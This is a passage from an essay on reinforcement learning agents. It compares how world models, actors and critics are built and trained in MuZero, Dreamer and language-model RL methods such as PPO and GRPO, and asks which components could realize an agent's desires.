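The representation function h turns the agent's observations into an internal state. The dynamics function g takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state. The prediction function f takes an internal state and returns a policy and a value. To imagine k steps ahead, MuZero runs h once and g k times. For a move and one reply to it, k is 2, and MuZero can apply f to any of the three resulting states.

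The function f consists of thin policy and value heads like those of AlphaGo Zero. Most of the weights are in h and g, which each have 16 residual blocks and, going by the layer sizes, about 19 million weights. In Go, an internal state is 92,416 numbers, 256 for each point on the board.

For the current position, the actor is h plus the policy head, as in any agent with a shared trunk. For an imagined position, the actor is h, one or more passes through g, and then the policy head, so the world model is part of both the actor's trunk and the critic's. Deleting g would make search impossible but leave the policy for the current position unchanged.

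To train the network, Schrittwieser and colleagues take a stretch of a recorded game and run the model alongside it for five steps, giving g the actions that the agent actually took. The loss is

Σₖ [reward error + value error + policy error] + c‖θ‖²,

with k running from 0 to 5. The target for the reward is the reward that arrived. The target for the policy is the share of its simulations that the search gave to each move. The target for the value is the final result in board games and, in Atari video games, ten steps of real reward plus the search's estimate of what follows.

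An error at the third imagined step passes back through f, three applications of g, and then h, so all three kinds of error can change the weights of both h and g. Training halves the gradient at each pass through g, whereas a stop-gradient would block it entirely.

None of these errors compares an internal state with the world, so the state doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen. In board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues also leave out the reward error, because no reward arrives before the end of the game. The dynamics function of the Go program therefore learns only from the errors in policy and value.

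### How the search combines them

MuZero chooses a move by running many simulations, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari. Each one starts from the current internal state and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score:

Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

P(a) is the policy head's probability for the action, N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, and Q(a) is their average result, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N is the sum of N(a) over all the actions available at that point. The full formula has another term that matters only in very large searches.

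Suppose the person in the kitchen has run nine simulations, eight of grinding beans and one of using the jar. The policy gives grinding a probability of 0.8 and the jar 0.2, and their average results are 0.6 and 0.5. Grinding scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 3/9 = 0.93, and the jar scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.88. The next simulation tries grinding again, but the second term in grinding's score shrinks each time it is tried, so a later simulation will try the jar.

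When a simulation reaches a state new to the search, g computes the state and the reward for getting there, and f computes a policy and a value. The result of the simulation is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards along the path and the value of the last state. After all the simulations, MuZero picks a real move according to how often they tried each one.

The search favors plans that score highly. In Atari, the score combines the critic's evaluation with the world model's predicted rewards. In Go, which has no intermediate rewards, the score comes from the critic alone, though the critic can evaluate only the states that g produces.

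### Value equivalence

A model that need not match the world still needs a standard of success. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose one. Let π be a policy and let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. Define

T v(s) = the average of r + γ v(s′),

where r is the reward that follows when the agent acts on π in state s, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. A model has its own version of T, which uses the rewards and next states that it predicts. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a given set of policies and functions, if the two versions agree for every policy and function in the set.

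A model can be value equivalent even if its predictions are always false. Suppose a faulty grinder works half the time, so switching it on leads either to coffee worth 10 or to nothing. A model that always predicts a cup of tea worth 5 is value equivalent, because it gives the right average value. It stops being value equivalent if we add a second value function that assigns 1 to tea and 0 to everything else, because the expected value is then 0 in the environment but 1 under the model.

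Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the class of value-equivalent models, and that enough of them leave only the true model. In a world with ten states and two actions, a transition model has 180 free parameters. With two independent policies, five independent functions leave at most 100 of those parameters free, and ten leave none.

The principle is meant to save capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that such a model can ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task. In Grimm and colleagues' experiments on small tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to maximize the probability of the observed next states, especially when the models were too small to capture everything. They interpret MuZero as applying the principle with an unusually demanding set of functions, because its model has to preserve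 the policy's outputs as well as the value.

By this standard, we can't tell whether a model is good without knowing which policies and value functions will use it. The world model therefore depends conceptually on the actor and critic, whether or not it shares their weights.

### Where MuZero's predictions fail

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero achieves value equivalence in practice. They trained 30 agents each on CartPole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then started from states the agents had visited and compared the total reward the model predicted for a series of actions with the total the real environment gave.

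For the agents' own behaviour, the models' predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead, but the errors grew with the number of steps, even within the length used in training. The researchers also tested every possible action sequence of a fixed length, such as all 256 sequences of eight pushes in CartPole. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later, so planning with those models was unlikely to find them.

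He and colleagues then ran the search without guidance from the policy head, treating all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the critic's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the dynamics function. The search worked to some extent in CartPole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy head's guidance restored, planning did better than the policy alone in CartPole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. A separate measurement in CartPole showed that the guidance helps by keeping the search near familiar actions, where the model makes smaller errors.

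This was a hard test because the random play in Lunar Lander could continue for 128 steps, although the model had trained on ten. In its standard form, with the critic in place, MuZero did much better with search than without it in all three games. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched a program with perfect knowledge of the rules, even when it searched for a hundred times longer than during training. But that search also used the policy head and the critic, so the result doesn't show how good the dynamics function is by itself.

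He and colleagues also cite two earlier studies. One found that MuZero's imagined transitions can diverge considerably from real ones. The other found that planning mainly helps the agent learn, and that in most domains a trained policy does about as well without planning. He and colleagues speculate that the model may mainly give the network a more powerful way to compute policies and values.

### Whether MuZero has a separate world model

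Researchers disagree about which parts of MuZero count as its world model. Schrittwieser and colleagues use "model" for the representation, dynamics and prediction functions together, which includes the policy and value heads. Jinke He and colleagues count only the representation and dynamics functions. The dynamics function, g, is by itself the strongest candidate for a distinct component, because it has its own weights and a clear role in the search.

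In Go, the same two errors train both g and h, so by the training-function criterion g seems to be just 16 more blocks of trunk, if the errors alone determine what a component is for. But g receives an action as an input, and training reduces the errors only if g's output leads to the right policy and value for the position after that action, which no ordinary trunk layer has to do. I would therefore consider how the weights reduce an error as well as which error they reduce. By that standard, g's function is to track what moves lead to.

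Results from He and colleagues point the other way. A world model is most useful for predicting what unfamiliar actions would do, such as running the grinder when it is empty, and MuZero's model tends to get those predictions wrong. g still seems to be more than an elaborate part of the actor and critic, because a world model can make errors about unfamiliar situations and still be a world model. But it is a thin one, and its independence from the actor is limited because it is reliable mainly for courses of action the actor already tends to take.

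EfficientZero, a later program, gives the dynamics function g more independence by adding an error term that compares the internal state g predicts with the one h computes from the next real observation. As a result, g has its own target even in a game without intermediate rewards. He et al. warn that their findings may not apply to programs with additional error terms like this one.

### DreamerV3

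*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) describes DreamerV3 as three networks that train at the same time: a world model, a critic and an actor. Each network has its own weights in the paper's equations.

The world model has an encoder, which turns each observation into a compact code called a latent. A sequence model keeps a running summary of past latents and actions, and a predictor estimates the next latent from this summary before the observation arrives. The summary and the latent together form the model state. Three output networks use this state to reconstruct the observation, predict the reward and predict whether the episode will continue.

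Errors in these three outputs train the model state directly. Of the three, reconstructing the observation contrasts most with MuZero, because it forces the state to keep information whether or not the task needs it. Two more errors measure the mismatch between the predicted latent and the encoded one. The first uses a stop-gradient to hold the encoded latent fixed and trains the prediction to match it. The second uses one to hold the prediction fixed and trains the encoder to produce latents that are easier to predict. The second error has a tenth of the weight of the first, so the predictions adapt to the encoder more than the encoder adapts to the predictions. Both errors switch off when the mismatch is small, because the encoder could otherwise make prediction trivial by recording almost nothing.

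The actor and critic learn from imagined sequences. Dreamer starts from a recorded situation, the actor picks an action, and the world model predicts the next state and its reward. This repeats for up to 16 steps. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes DreamerV3's imagined sequences as latent states rather than images. The actor and critic then learn much as in other actor-critic agents, but from the imagined rewards. A stop-gradient holds the advantage fixed while the actor's weights change.

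In the full Dreamer agent, the critic's error apparently helps shape the world model, although the equations suggest that the actor and critic only use it. Hafner and colleagues report an experiment on 14 tasks in which they stopped different errors from shaping the model's representations, and the errors they list include value prediction. The critic's error probably reaches the model through a second critic loss, which Dreamer applies to recorded experience with a weight of 0.3. The critic's influence is probably modest, because performance in the experiment depended mainly on reconstruction and much less on reward and value errors. The actor influences the world model indirectly, because its choices determine which observations the model trains on.

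When DreamerV3 plays, it samples an action from the actor without looking ahead. The encoder and the sequence model still supply the actor's input, but the agent no longer needs the critic, the predicted rewards or the reconstructed images. It uses the world model to keep track of the current state, and simulates future states only during training.

The contrast with MuZero is not absolute. *MuDreamer* (2024) presents a version of DreamerV3 that learns its world model without reconstructing observations.

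### Dreamer 4

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) put the policy, value and reward outputs on a single large world model. Their agent, Dreamer 4, has 2 billion weights. A tokenizer with 400 million weights compresses video frames, and a transformer with 1.6 billion, the kind of network behind most language models, predicts how the compressed video continues after given actions. Training has three stages.

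| Stage | What the network learns | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| World model pretraining | To compress video, then to predict it | Tokenizer, then transformer |
| Agent finetuning | To predict video, recorded human actions and rewards | Transformer, policy head, reward head |
| Imagination training | To estimate value and choose better actions in imagined sequences | Policy head, value head |

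In the second stage, the researchers insert extra inputs called agent tokens, which carry the current task, and the heads take the transformer's output for these tokens as input. The agent tokens can draw on everything else in the transformer, but nothing else can draw on them, so the task can affect the predicted video only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, the model might predict that a diamond will appear because the agent's task is to find one.

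This one-way arrangement is roughly the reverse of a stop-gradient. The heads' errors still flow back and change the transformer, but information about the task can't flow forward into the video predictions. An actor can therefore help shape a world model's weights during training, but while the model is making predictions, the actor can affect them only through its actions.

The third stage freezes the transformer, so the actor and critic share a trunk that neither can change. The critic also has an unusually narrow influence on the actor, because the policy update uses only the sign of the advantage. An action that beats expectations by 3 points counts the same as one that beats them by 0.1. By the weak-coupling criterion, the two are about as separate as an actor and critic on one trunk could be.

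Hafner and colleagues add that training the whole transformer in the third stage works slightly better but takes more computation. Training must then keep the error terms for video, reward and the earlier policy "to preserve their functions", which guards against the side effect seen in the two-unit network.

The world model can also run with a different actor. Hafner and colleagues had a person play Minecraft inside it with a mouse and keyboard, and the person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The policy head, however, can't work without the transformer. The features that the transformer learned from video were also useful for action. A policy that copied human players did better when it started from the world model than from Gemma 3, a general vision-language model. After imagination training, the full agent obtained diamonds in 0.7 percent of hour-long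 games without ever practising in the real game.

### Whether a supplier of inputs is part of the realizer

The three programs differ in what shapes the world model and in what they use when they act.

| | MuZero | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main errors behind the world model | Policy, value and, in Atari, reward | Reconstruction, latent prediction, reward | Video prediction, then also actions and reward |
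| Effect of the critic's error on it | Direct | Apparently some | None in the usual third stage |
| Source of actions in play | Search through imagined states | Actor | Policy head |
| Use of the critic in play | Evaluates imagined states | None | None |

In both versions of Dreamer, the actor and critic get all their information about the situation from the world model. This dependence alone doesn't make the world model part of what realizes the agent's desires. A person who wants coffee needs eyes to find the grinder, but the eyes are not part of the desire. Craver's criterion would include the encoder in the mechanism for choosing, since changing the encoder changes the choice. But that mechanism also contains beliefs, such as the belief that the grinder is on the shelf, so it is broader than what realizes a desire.

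One could instead ask which parts of an agent have to change for its desire to change. An engineer could freeze Dreamer 4's transformer after the second stage and train two sets of policy and value heads on it, one for finding diamonds and one for collecting wood. The two agents would predict the same consequences for the same actions but pursue different goals. This suggests that the desires are in the heads, but the comparison only identifies what makes the desires different. Two keys that differ only in their teeth each still include a shaft, and the shared transformer may likewise be part of what realizes each desire.

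Leaving out the world model is harder to justify for MuZero than for Dreamer. MuZero's internal states were trained only to help predict the policy, value and reward in one game, so they may lack the information a new value head would need for a different goal. MuZero's representations therefore depend much more on its goal than Dreamer's do, even though h, g and f are distinct networks.

On the reward theory, Dreamer's world model does more than supply inputs. An ordinary actor-critic agent gets its reward from the environment's code, but when Dreamer trains its actor and critic on imagined trajectories, the rewards come from the reward predictor, which Hafner and colleagues treat as part of DreamerV3's world model. If the agent constitutes anything as a reward in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense, the link from the latent state to this predictor is the natural candidate. On Pober's version of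 the theory, the candidate is the critic, and on the action-based theory, it is the actor. The three theories therefore pick out different weights in the same agent, as the question about realizers presupposes.

A critic of this proposal could say that the reward predictor is only a belief about what reward the environment will give. It was trained to match real rewards, and its predictions can be true or false. But it also drives learning, which is the role that matters in the reward theory. Pober's dispute with Arpaly and Schroeder about expected reward is also over whether one state can play both roles.

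### Evaluations that feed further processing

The last row of the table also matters because of a 2026 talk by Butlin, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, which asks what it would take for a state of an AI system to feel good or bad. He proposes that the state must be conscious, must pick out something current or imagined, such as an action or a situation, and must motivate a response that amounts to an evaluation of that thing, perhaps by causing the system to learn. He tentatively adds that the state should not cause actions directly but should be an input to further cognition. The talk is about experience, not desire, but this last condition is a more specific version of the output-use criterion.

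Butlin's example is AlphaGo's value network, whose evaluations change the probability of the moves that lead to the positions it evaluates. This happens during play and doesn't require a reward signal or learning. He contrasts it with a network that just outputs scores for the available actions. Those scores are more like feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of evaluation.

MuZero's search, like AlphaGo's, averages value estimates and compares the results before it selects a move. In an agent that doesn't plan, the critic's estimates are used only for learning, which may be enough for Butlin's condition about motivation, and they aren't used at all once training stops. DreamerV3's critic is an intermediate case, because it evaluates imagined situations, as MuZero's does, but only during training. It influences later behaviour only through the changes it has already made to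 the actor's weights.

A world model can also serve only to improve the agent's representation of its current state. *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that learns to predict transitions for this purpose and never searches through them.

How an agent uses an output can also change with a single setting. If MuZero runs only one simulation, it chooses its move from the policy head alone, and the critic's estimate has no effect. With fifty simulations, the same estimate helps to decide the move. It would be odd to say that the agent gains a critic when someone raises this number. A defender of the criterion can reply that it concerns how the system is set up to use its outputs. MuZero already has a search procedure designed to use the value estimates, whereas someone would have to write one for an agent that doesn't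 plan.

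## Language models: a value head added for training and then removed

Unlike MuZero, which still has its critic when it plays, a language model usually has no critic by the time the public uses it. Its developers either deleted the critic after training or trained the model without one. This is a difficulty for any theory on which the critic realizes an agent's desires.

### PPO with four networks

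A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) notes that the usual way of training such a model with PPO keeps four networks in memory at once.

| Network | What it computes | How often | Does this training change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
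| Policy | A probability for every possible next token | Every token | Yes |
| Critic | The reward to expect, given the text so far | Every token | Yes |
| Reference model | The probabilities the policy gave before this training | Every token | No |
| Reward model | A score for the answer | Once, at the end | No |

Developers train the reward model beforehand to predict which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, a program that checks the answer often replaces it. The reference model is a frozen copy of the original policy. Training penalizes the policy for drifting far from this copy, which discourages strange text that happens to get a high score from the reward model.

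Suppose a model solves a maths problem in four steps, and before each step the critic estimates the chance of success, giving 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6. The final answer is right and earns a reward of 1. The second step looks like a slip that the model later repaired. PPO can score that step by the change in the critic's estimate, which fell from 0.7 to 0.3. This gives a temporal-difference error of −0.4 and makes the step less likely in future. PPO can also subtract the estimate before the step from the final reward, which gives 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 and makes the step more likely. A setting called λ mixes the two methods, from only the first at λ = 0 to only the second at λ = 1. Relying more on the critic's later estimates, called *bootstrapping*, makes the training signal less noisy but passes on the critic's mistakes.

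### A second network or a second head

Developers can put the critic on the policy's own trunk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula for the value head,

V(s) = **w** · **h** + b,

where **h** is the trunk's output at the latest token. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, **h** has 8,192 numbers, so a value head would have 8,193 weights, about one for every 8.5 million in the model. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) describes a policy and value model built this way, as one network with two final layers.

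The alternative is a separate critic, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It often starts as a copy of the policy, like the copied trunk imagined earlier for the CartPole agent. The two copies then train on different errors, and their weights diverge.

When researchers have compared the two designs, separate critics have mostly done better than critics that share a network with the policy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that separate networks clearly outperformed a shared one but used more memory. Using separate networks also let the developers initialize the critic with the reward model's weights. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) tested both designs with a different algorithm, which learns from recorded answers. The best two-network version won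 about 70 percent of direct comparisons with the best one-network version.

The reward model, which scores answers, could in principle share the trunk too, as one more head on the policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes several unsuccessful attempts to do this. The reward model had at most 60,000 examples and the policy had 2 million episodes, so the shared network could not stay good at both tasks without overfitting the smaller set.

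Some recent critics also take as input things that the policy must not receive, such as a reference solution. Such a critic can't simply use the policy's trunk output, because the policy would then have received the solution too.

Developers normally discard the critic once training ends, as *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes. This can mean deleting billions of weights if the critic is a separate network, but only 8,193 if it is a value head on a model like Llama 3 70B. Neither deletion changes the policy, just as deleting the CartPole agent's value head doesn't change its policy.

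### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without a critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program scores each one and compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The first answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = +1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers the probability of every token in the other three. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

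The method treats all tokens in an answer alike, so if the first answer contained the slip from the earlier example, the slip would also get +1.73. But the method saves the memory that a critic needs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts two sets of model weights instead of three, excluding the reward model, and adds that GRPO often needs many more answers per question.

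The group average still serves part of the critic's function. In the example, 0.25 estimates the expected reward for the question, which a critic would have tried to predict before the first token. But the training program calculates this average by arithmetic, without a network, and few people would attribute a desire to that calculation.

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) argues that training without a critic is "not value-free". Under simplifying assumptions, including that token choice is continuous, GRPO's average update resembles one that follows the gradient of a value function. This describes how training changes the weights and leaves open whether the trained model estimates value when it writes.

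### Critics in 2025 and 2026

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) say in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. Li and colleagues cite recent models that the DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax teams trained without a value network. Both accounts can cover only developers who publish their methods.

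The critic was removed partly because it used computing resources and partly because its estimates were poor. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes PPO's failures on long chains of reasoning to a biased critic, which doesn't pass the reward at the end of an answer back to the early tokens. *TPPO* (2026) gives examples in which the critic is wrong about whether a step raised or lowered the chance of success, as measured by repeated sampling. Li and colleagues disagree about the cause of PPO's failures. Their PPO runs also failed when they updated the policy many times on each batch of answers, but became stable when they made only one update per batch.

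Several groups have brought critics back. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) describes a critic that reasons in words before it gives an estimate. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a separate critic so that the model can learn from each answer as soon as it is finished, without waiting for the rest of a group. They update the critic twice for each policy update and freeze the critic's attention layers, which had made its training unstable. With the same limits on how far the policy could move, their method scored 97.3 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, while GRPO scored 93.5 percent. On a software repair test, the scores were 29.8 and 27.0 percent. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion weights, used the method for part of its training.

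In *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a lighter version of the same method, without training the critic in advance. It did better than GRPO on tasks with many turns but worse on single-turn reasoning.

The number of answers per update may explain some of this disagreement. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally did better with few answers and that GRPO caught up as the number grew. For agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands, PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points with 128 or 512 answers per update, but with 2,048 the methods were within 0.6 points of each other. Hou and colleagues used 128. GRPO also needed more answers to catch up on harder and longer tasks. These results suggest that a critic helps an agent learn more from scarce data, and that an agent with enough data can learn much the same behaviour without one.

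### What is left for the reward theory

Suppose three teams start from the same language model and train it differently, one using PPO with a separate critic, one using PPO with a value head, and one using GRPO, which has no critic. Suppose also that the three released models happen to give the same answers to everything. If the critic realizes a model's desires, the first model has lost the part that realized its desires, the second has lost the 8,193 weights of that part that made up its value head, and the third never had such a part. It would be strange to conclude that models with identical answers want different things.

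A reward theorist can accept some strange results here, because the theory is about mechanisms, not behaviour. Pober's light bulb analogy also lets a desire exist while nothing activates it, but deleting the critic is more like removing the bulb than switching it off. A released model's weights also usually stay fixed, so rewards would teach it nothing lasting even if the critic remained.

A person who took a drug that stopped her from learning for an afternoon, but left the rest of her mental life alone, would presumably still want lunch. This is consistent with the theory, since her reward system would be intact and the drug would only stop it from causing learning. A released model is in the same position only if its trunk still contains something that evaluates outcomes.

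Ringer points out that a model never receives its training reward, which is a reason to doubt that this reward could supply it. Butlin accepts the point but makes an exception for models that read earlier rewards as part of their input and can connect those rewards with earlier actions.

### Prediction errors in a model with no critic

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a small game in which it chose left or right to reach one of two places, then left or right again for a reward. The prompt recorded its earlier choices and rewards. Llama played 30 rounds in each of 100 runs, with random moves in the first seven rounds. It scored well above chance and often found the best route. Its weights never changed, so any learning came from processing the growing prompt.

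Llama's choices resembled those of a simple algorithm, Q-learning, which uses temporal-difference errors to learn the value of each action. To look for such errors inside Llama, the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder* for each of its 80 blocks of layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a block's output as a combination of a few features from a larger set, which can separate quantities that many units encode together. The feature that correlated best with Q-learning's errors, at 0.58, was in block 34.

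To test causation, the researchers set that feature to zero before each choice and passed the altered output to the later blocks. Llama then scored significantly worse, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the feature that matched the errors least to zero did not make the choices look less like Q-learning. When the researchers held the error feature at −10 instead of zero, later features matched both the values and the errors less well.

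This is better evidence than a correlation, but it has limits. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation. The researchers trained the autoencoders on the same games they used them to explain, the study covers one model, and Demircan and colleagues don't know how Llama computes the feature. The comparison was also a weak test, because a feature unrelated to prediction errors may be unrelated to the game too. Removing a feature that mattered to the game in some other way would have been a harder test.

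Two further experiments make the result harder to interpret as a sign of desire. In one, Llama read a record of another agent finding its way through a grid and predicted the agent's next moves. Some of Llama's features again matched temporal-difference errors, and removing four of them made its predictions worse. But these errors belonged to the agent in the record, and a system can track what another agent wants without wanting it too. Butlin raises a related doubt by attributing evaluative representations in language models more to persona modelling than to reinforcement learning.

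The other experiment had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of linked names and predicted the next name. One feature matched the temporal-difference errors of an algorithm that learns which names tend to follow which, and removing it lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent. So a temporal-difference error can track predictions of what comes next without involving reward or value.

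### Value units in reasoning models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a representation of value inside language models. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's trunk whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe worked about as well when it could read less than 1 percent of the trunk's units. They then set the top 1 percent of these "value neurons" to zero in a model trained for reasoning, one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent across the four layers they tried, whereas removing the same number of random units left it at 74.6 percent. In one layer, removing the value neurons hardly affected the model's recall of facts.

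If these units do encode value, they probably don't come from training with a value head. Two models trained from the same base model with different reinforcement learning had many of these units in the same positions, which suggests that the units were already in the base model. Xu and colleagues also found such units in several ordinary chat models.

The researchers call the causal results preliminary. Some of the units they removed may be ones with unusually large activity, and removing such units could disrupt a network regardless of what the units encode. The probe's predictions were also only modestly accurate. Before the model had written anything, the probe ranked a success above a failure 67 percent of the time on average, compared with 62 percent when using only the length of the question.

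### Reading a critic out or making one

The value head may only have read out an estimate that the trunk had already made. The head's small size supports this, because it can compute a weighted sum of the trunk's output but is too simple to compute whether a proof is going well.

A probe is itself a value head, though, added after training without changing the trunk. A trunk output of 8,192 numbers allows an enormous number of other read-outs, and we would not say that it contains a component for each. A read-out may also rely on signs of a problem's difficulty. After 256 tokens of an answer, the critic that Li and colleagues trained could already separate later successes from failures very well, but largely because it recognized hard problems. Among attempts at the same problem, it began near chance and improved only as it read more of the reasoning. A model needs to represent a problem's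 features to solve it, and a head can turn these into a forecast that the model itself never makes. Removing the head leaves those features in the trunk, but they are not an estimate of success.

Under the output-use criterion, by contrast, a critic exists only while something uses its estimates. Li and colleagues froze their critic and used its score for a finished answer as the reward for further training. The score favoured short answers even among equally correct ones, so a policy trained on the raw score stopped reasoning. After they corrected for length and reduced the score to pass or fail, the policy did as well as one trained with a program that checked its answers. The critic's weights were unchanged, but its role had shifted from predicting reward to supplying it. A criterion based on use captures that change, unlike one based on what the weights encode.

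Applied to desire, however, this answer has the odd implication that someone could end a model's desire by stopping a training program, without changing the model. A job title can depend on outside events in this way, since a referee stops being one when the match ends, but wants don't usually depend on what happens to a machine elsewhere.

The two-unit network suggests how to combine the answers. Deleting its value head leaves h₂ unused, though an engineer who remembered the read-out weights (1, 2) could restore the critic exactly. If the policy itself read h₂ and became less likely to act when it was low, an estimate would still be in use after the head was removed, and it would count under both answers. For a released model, we therefore need to find out whether its own later layers use value information as an evaluation. One could test this by lowering the apparent chance of success along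 a direction in the trunk and seeing whether the model abandons its approach or checks its work, or just gets worse at mathematics. Xu and colleagues' results don't distinguish these two possibilities.

Demircan and colleagues come closer, because removing the error feature made Llama's choices less like a reward-learning agent's. If that result holds up, a reward theorist could say that Llama constitutes points in the game as a reward, since reading about them contributes to a signal that changes what it does next. The desire would need no value head or reinforcement learning, but it would last only as long as the prompt. When a released model isn't learning from rewards in its prompt, any value estimates it uses would only help it choose its words. They would therefore be part of the actor, which fits the action-based theory better than the reward theory.

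## Agents whose policy and value are read from one output

Every actor and critic described so far has some weights of its own, though the critic in the CartPole example has only the 513 in its value head. In some agents, the actor and critic share all their weights. The network has a single head that outputs one score per action, and a formula turns those scores into both a policy and a value.

### Deriving policy and value from one set of scores

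The formula belongs to entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Let Q(a) be the reward to expect after action a. An agent that chooses with probabilities π then gets, on average,

Σ π(a) Q(a) + t H(π),

where H is entropy and t, the *temperature*, sets the size of the bonus. To find the best policy, define

V = t log Σ exp(Q(a)/t) and π\*(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/t).

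Defining V this way makes the probabilities π\*(a) add up to 1. The second equation also says that Q(a) = V + t log π\*(a). Putting this into the agent's average gives

V − t D_KL(π ‖ π\*).

This is highest when π equals π\*, because D_KL is then zero. So π\* is the best policy, and V is the most the agent can get, including the bonus. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) gives a more general derivation, in which the agent is penalized for departing from a reference policy.

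Suppose there are two actions, with Q = (1, 2) and temperature t = 1. The sum of exp(Q/t) over the actions is 2.718 + 7.389 = 10.107, so V is 2.313 and the policy is (0.269, 0.731). Expected reward makes up 1.731 of V, and the entropy bonus makes up the other 0.582. At a temperature of 0.1, V would be almost exactly 2, and the agent would nearly always take the second action.

| Scores | Value | Policy |
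|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2.313 | 0.269, 0.731 |
| 6, 7 | 7.313 | 0.269, 0.731 |
| 1, 3 | 3.127 | 0.119, 0.881 |
| 2, 1 | 2.313 | 0.731, 0.269 |
| 1.620, 1.620 | 2.313 | 0.500, 0.500 |

Adding 5 to both scores raises the value by 5 but doesn't change the policy, which depends only on the difference between the scores. The action values can therefore change without affecting the policy, but any change in the policy requires a change in at least one action value.

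Whether this agent passes the test of separate modifiability depends on what we call the critic. If the critic is the set of action values, the agent fails, because the policy can't change unless the action values do, and Sternberg's test requires that each can change without the other. If the critic is the state value V, as in A2C, the agent passes. The second row of the table changes only the value, and the last two rows change only the policy. Any value can be combined with any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, since setting Q = V + t log π produces both.

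Oddly, an agent with one head passes the test for double dissociation. The dissociation here is between two quantities, which is weaker than a dissociation between two mechanisms. A ship's distance and bearing from a port can also vary independently, but a navigator calculates both from the same two coordinates, and nobody would infer that the ship has a separate part for each.

The actor and critic are the same component by the separate-parts criterion, since they share every weight. Mutual manipulability doesn't separate them either, because changing either score alone changes both the policy and the value. Each score is therefore part of both the mechanism for choosing and the mechanism for evaluating.

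### Unified path consistency learning

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent of this kind. Their method starts from an equation that links the values of successive states:

V(s) − γV(s′) = r − t log π(a|s),

where action a leads from s to s′ and earns r, and γ is the discount. The best policy and its values satisfy this equation for every state and action. The converse also holds, so a policy and values that satisfy it everywhere must be the best ones.

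In the example, suppose both actions end the episode, with rewards of 1 and 2, so that V(s′) is zero. The right-hand side is 1 + 1.313 = 2.313 for the first action and 2 + 0.313 = 2.313 for the second. The first action's reward is lower by 1, but its lower probability makes the second term higher by 1.

Path consistency learning (PCL) trains an agent to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of an equation that relates its policy to its value estimates over several steps. The original version uses separate models for the policy and the value. Unified PCL uses a single model and calculates both from the scores it outputs.

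Suppose the agent takes the second action and earns 3 instead of 2. The gap is then 3 + 0.313 − 2.313 = 1. The gap depends on the scores in two ways, through log π and through V, so the correction has two parts. With a step size of 0.1, they are:

| Part of the correction | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Through the policy | −0.027 | +0.027 |
| Through the value | +0.027 | +0.073 |
| Total | 0 | +0.100 |

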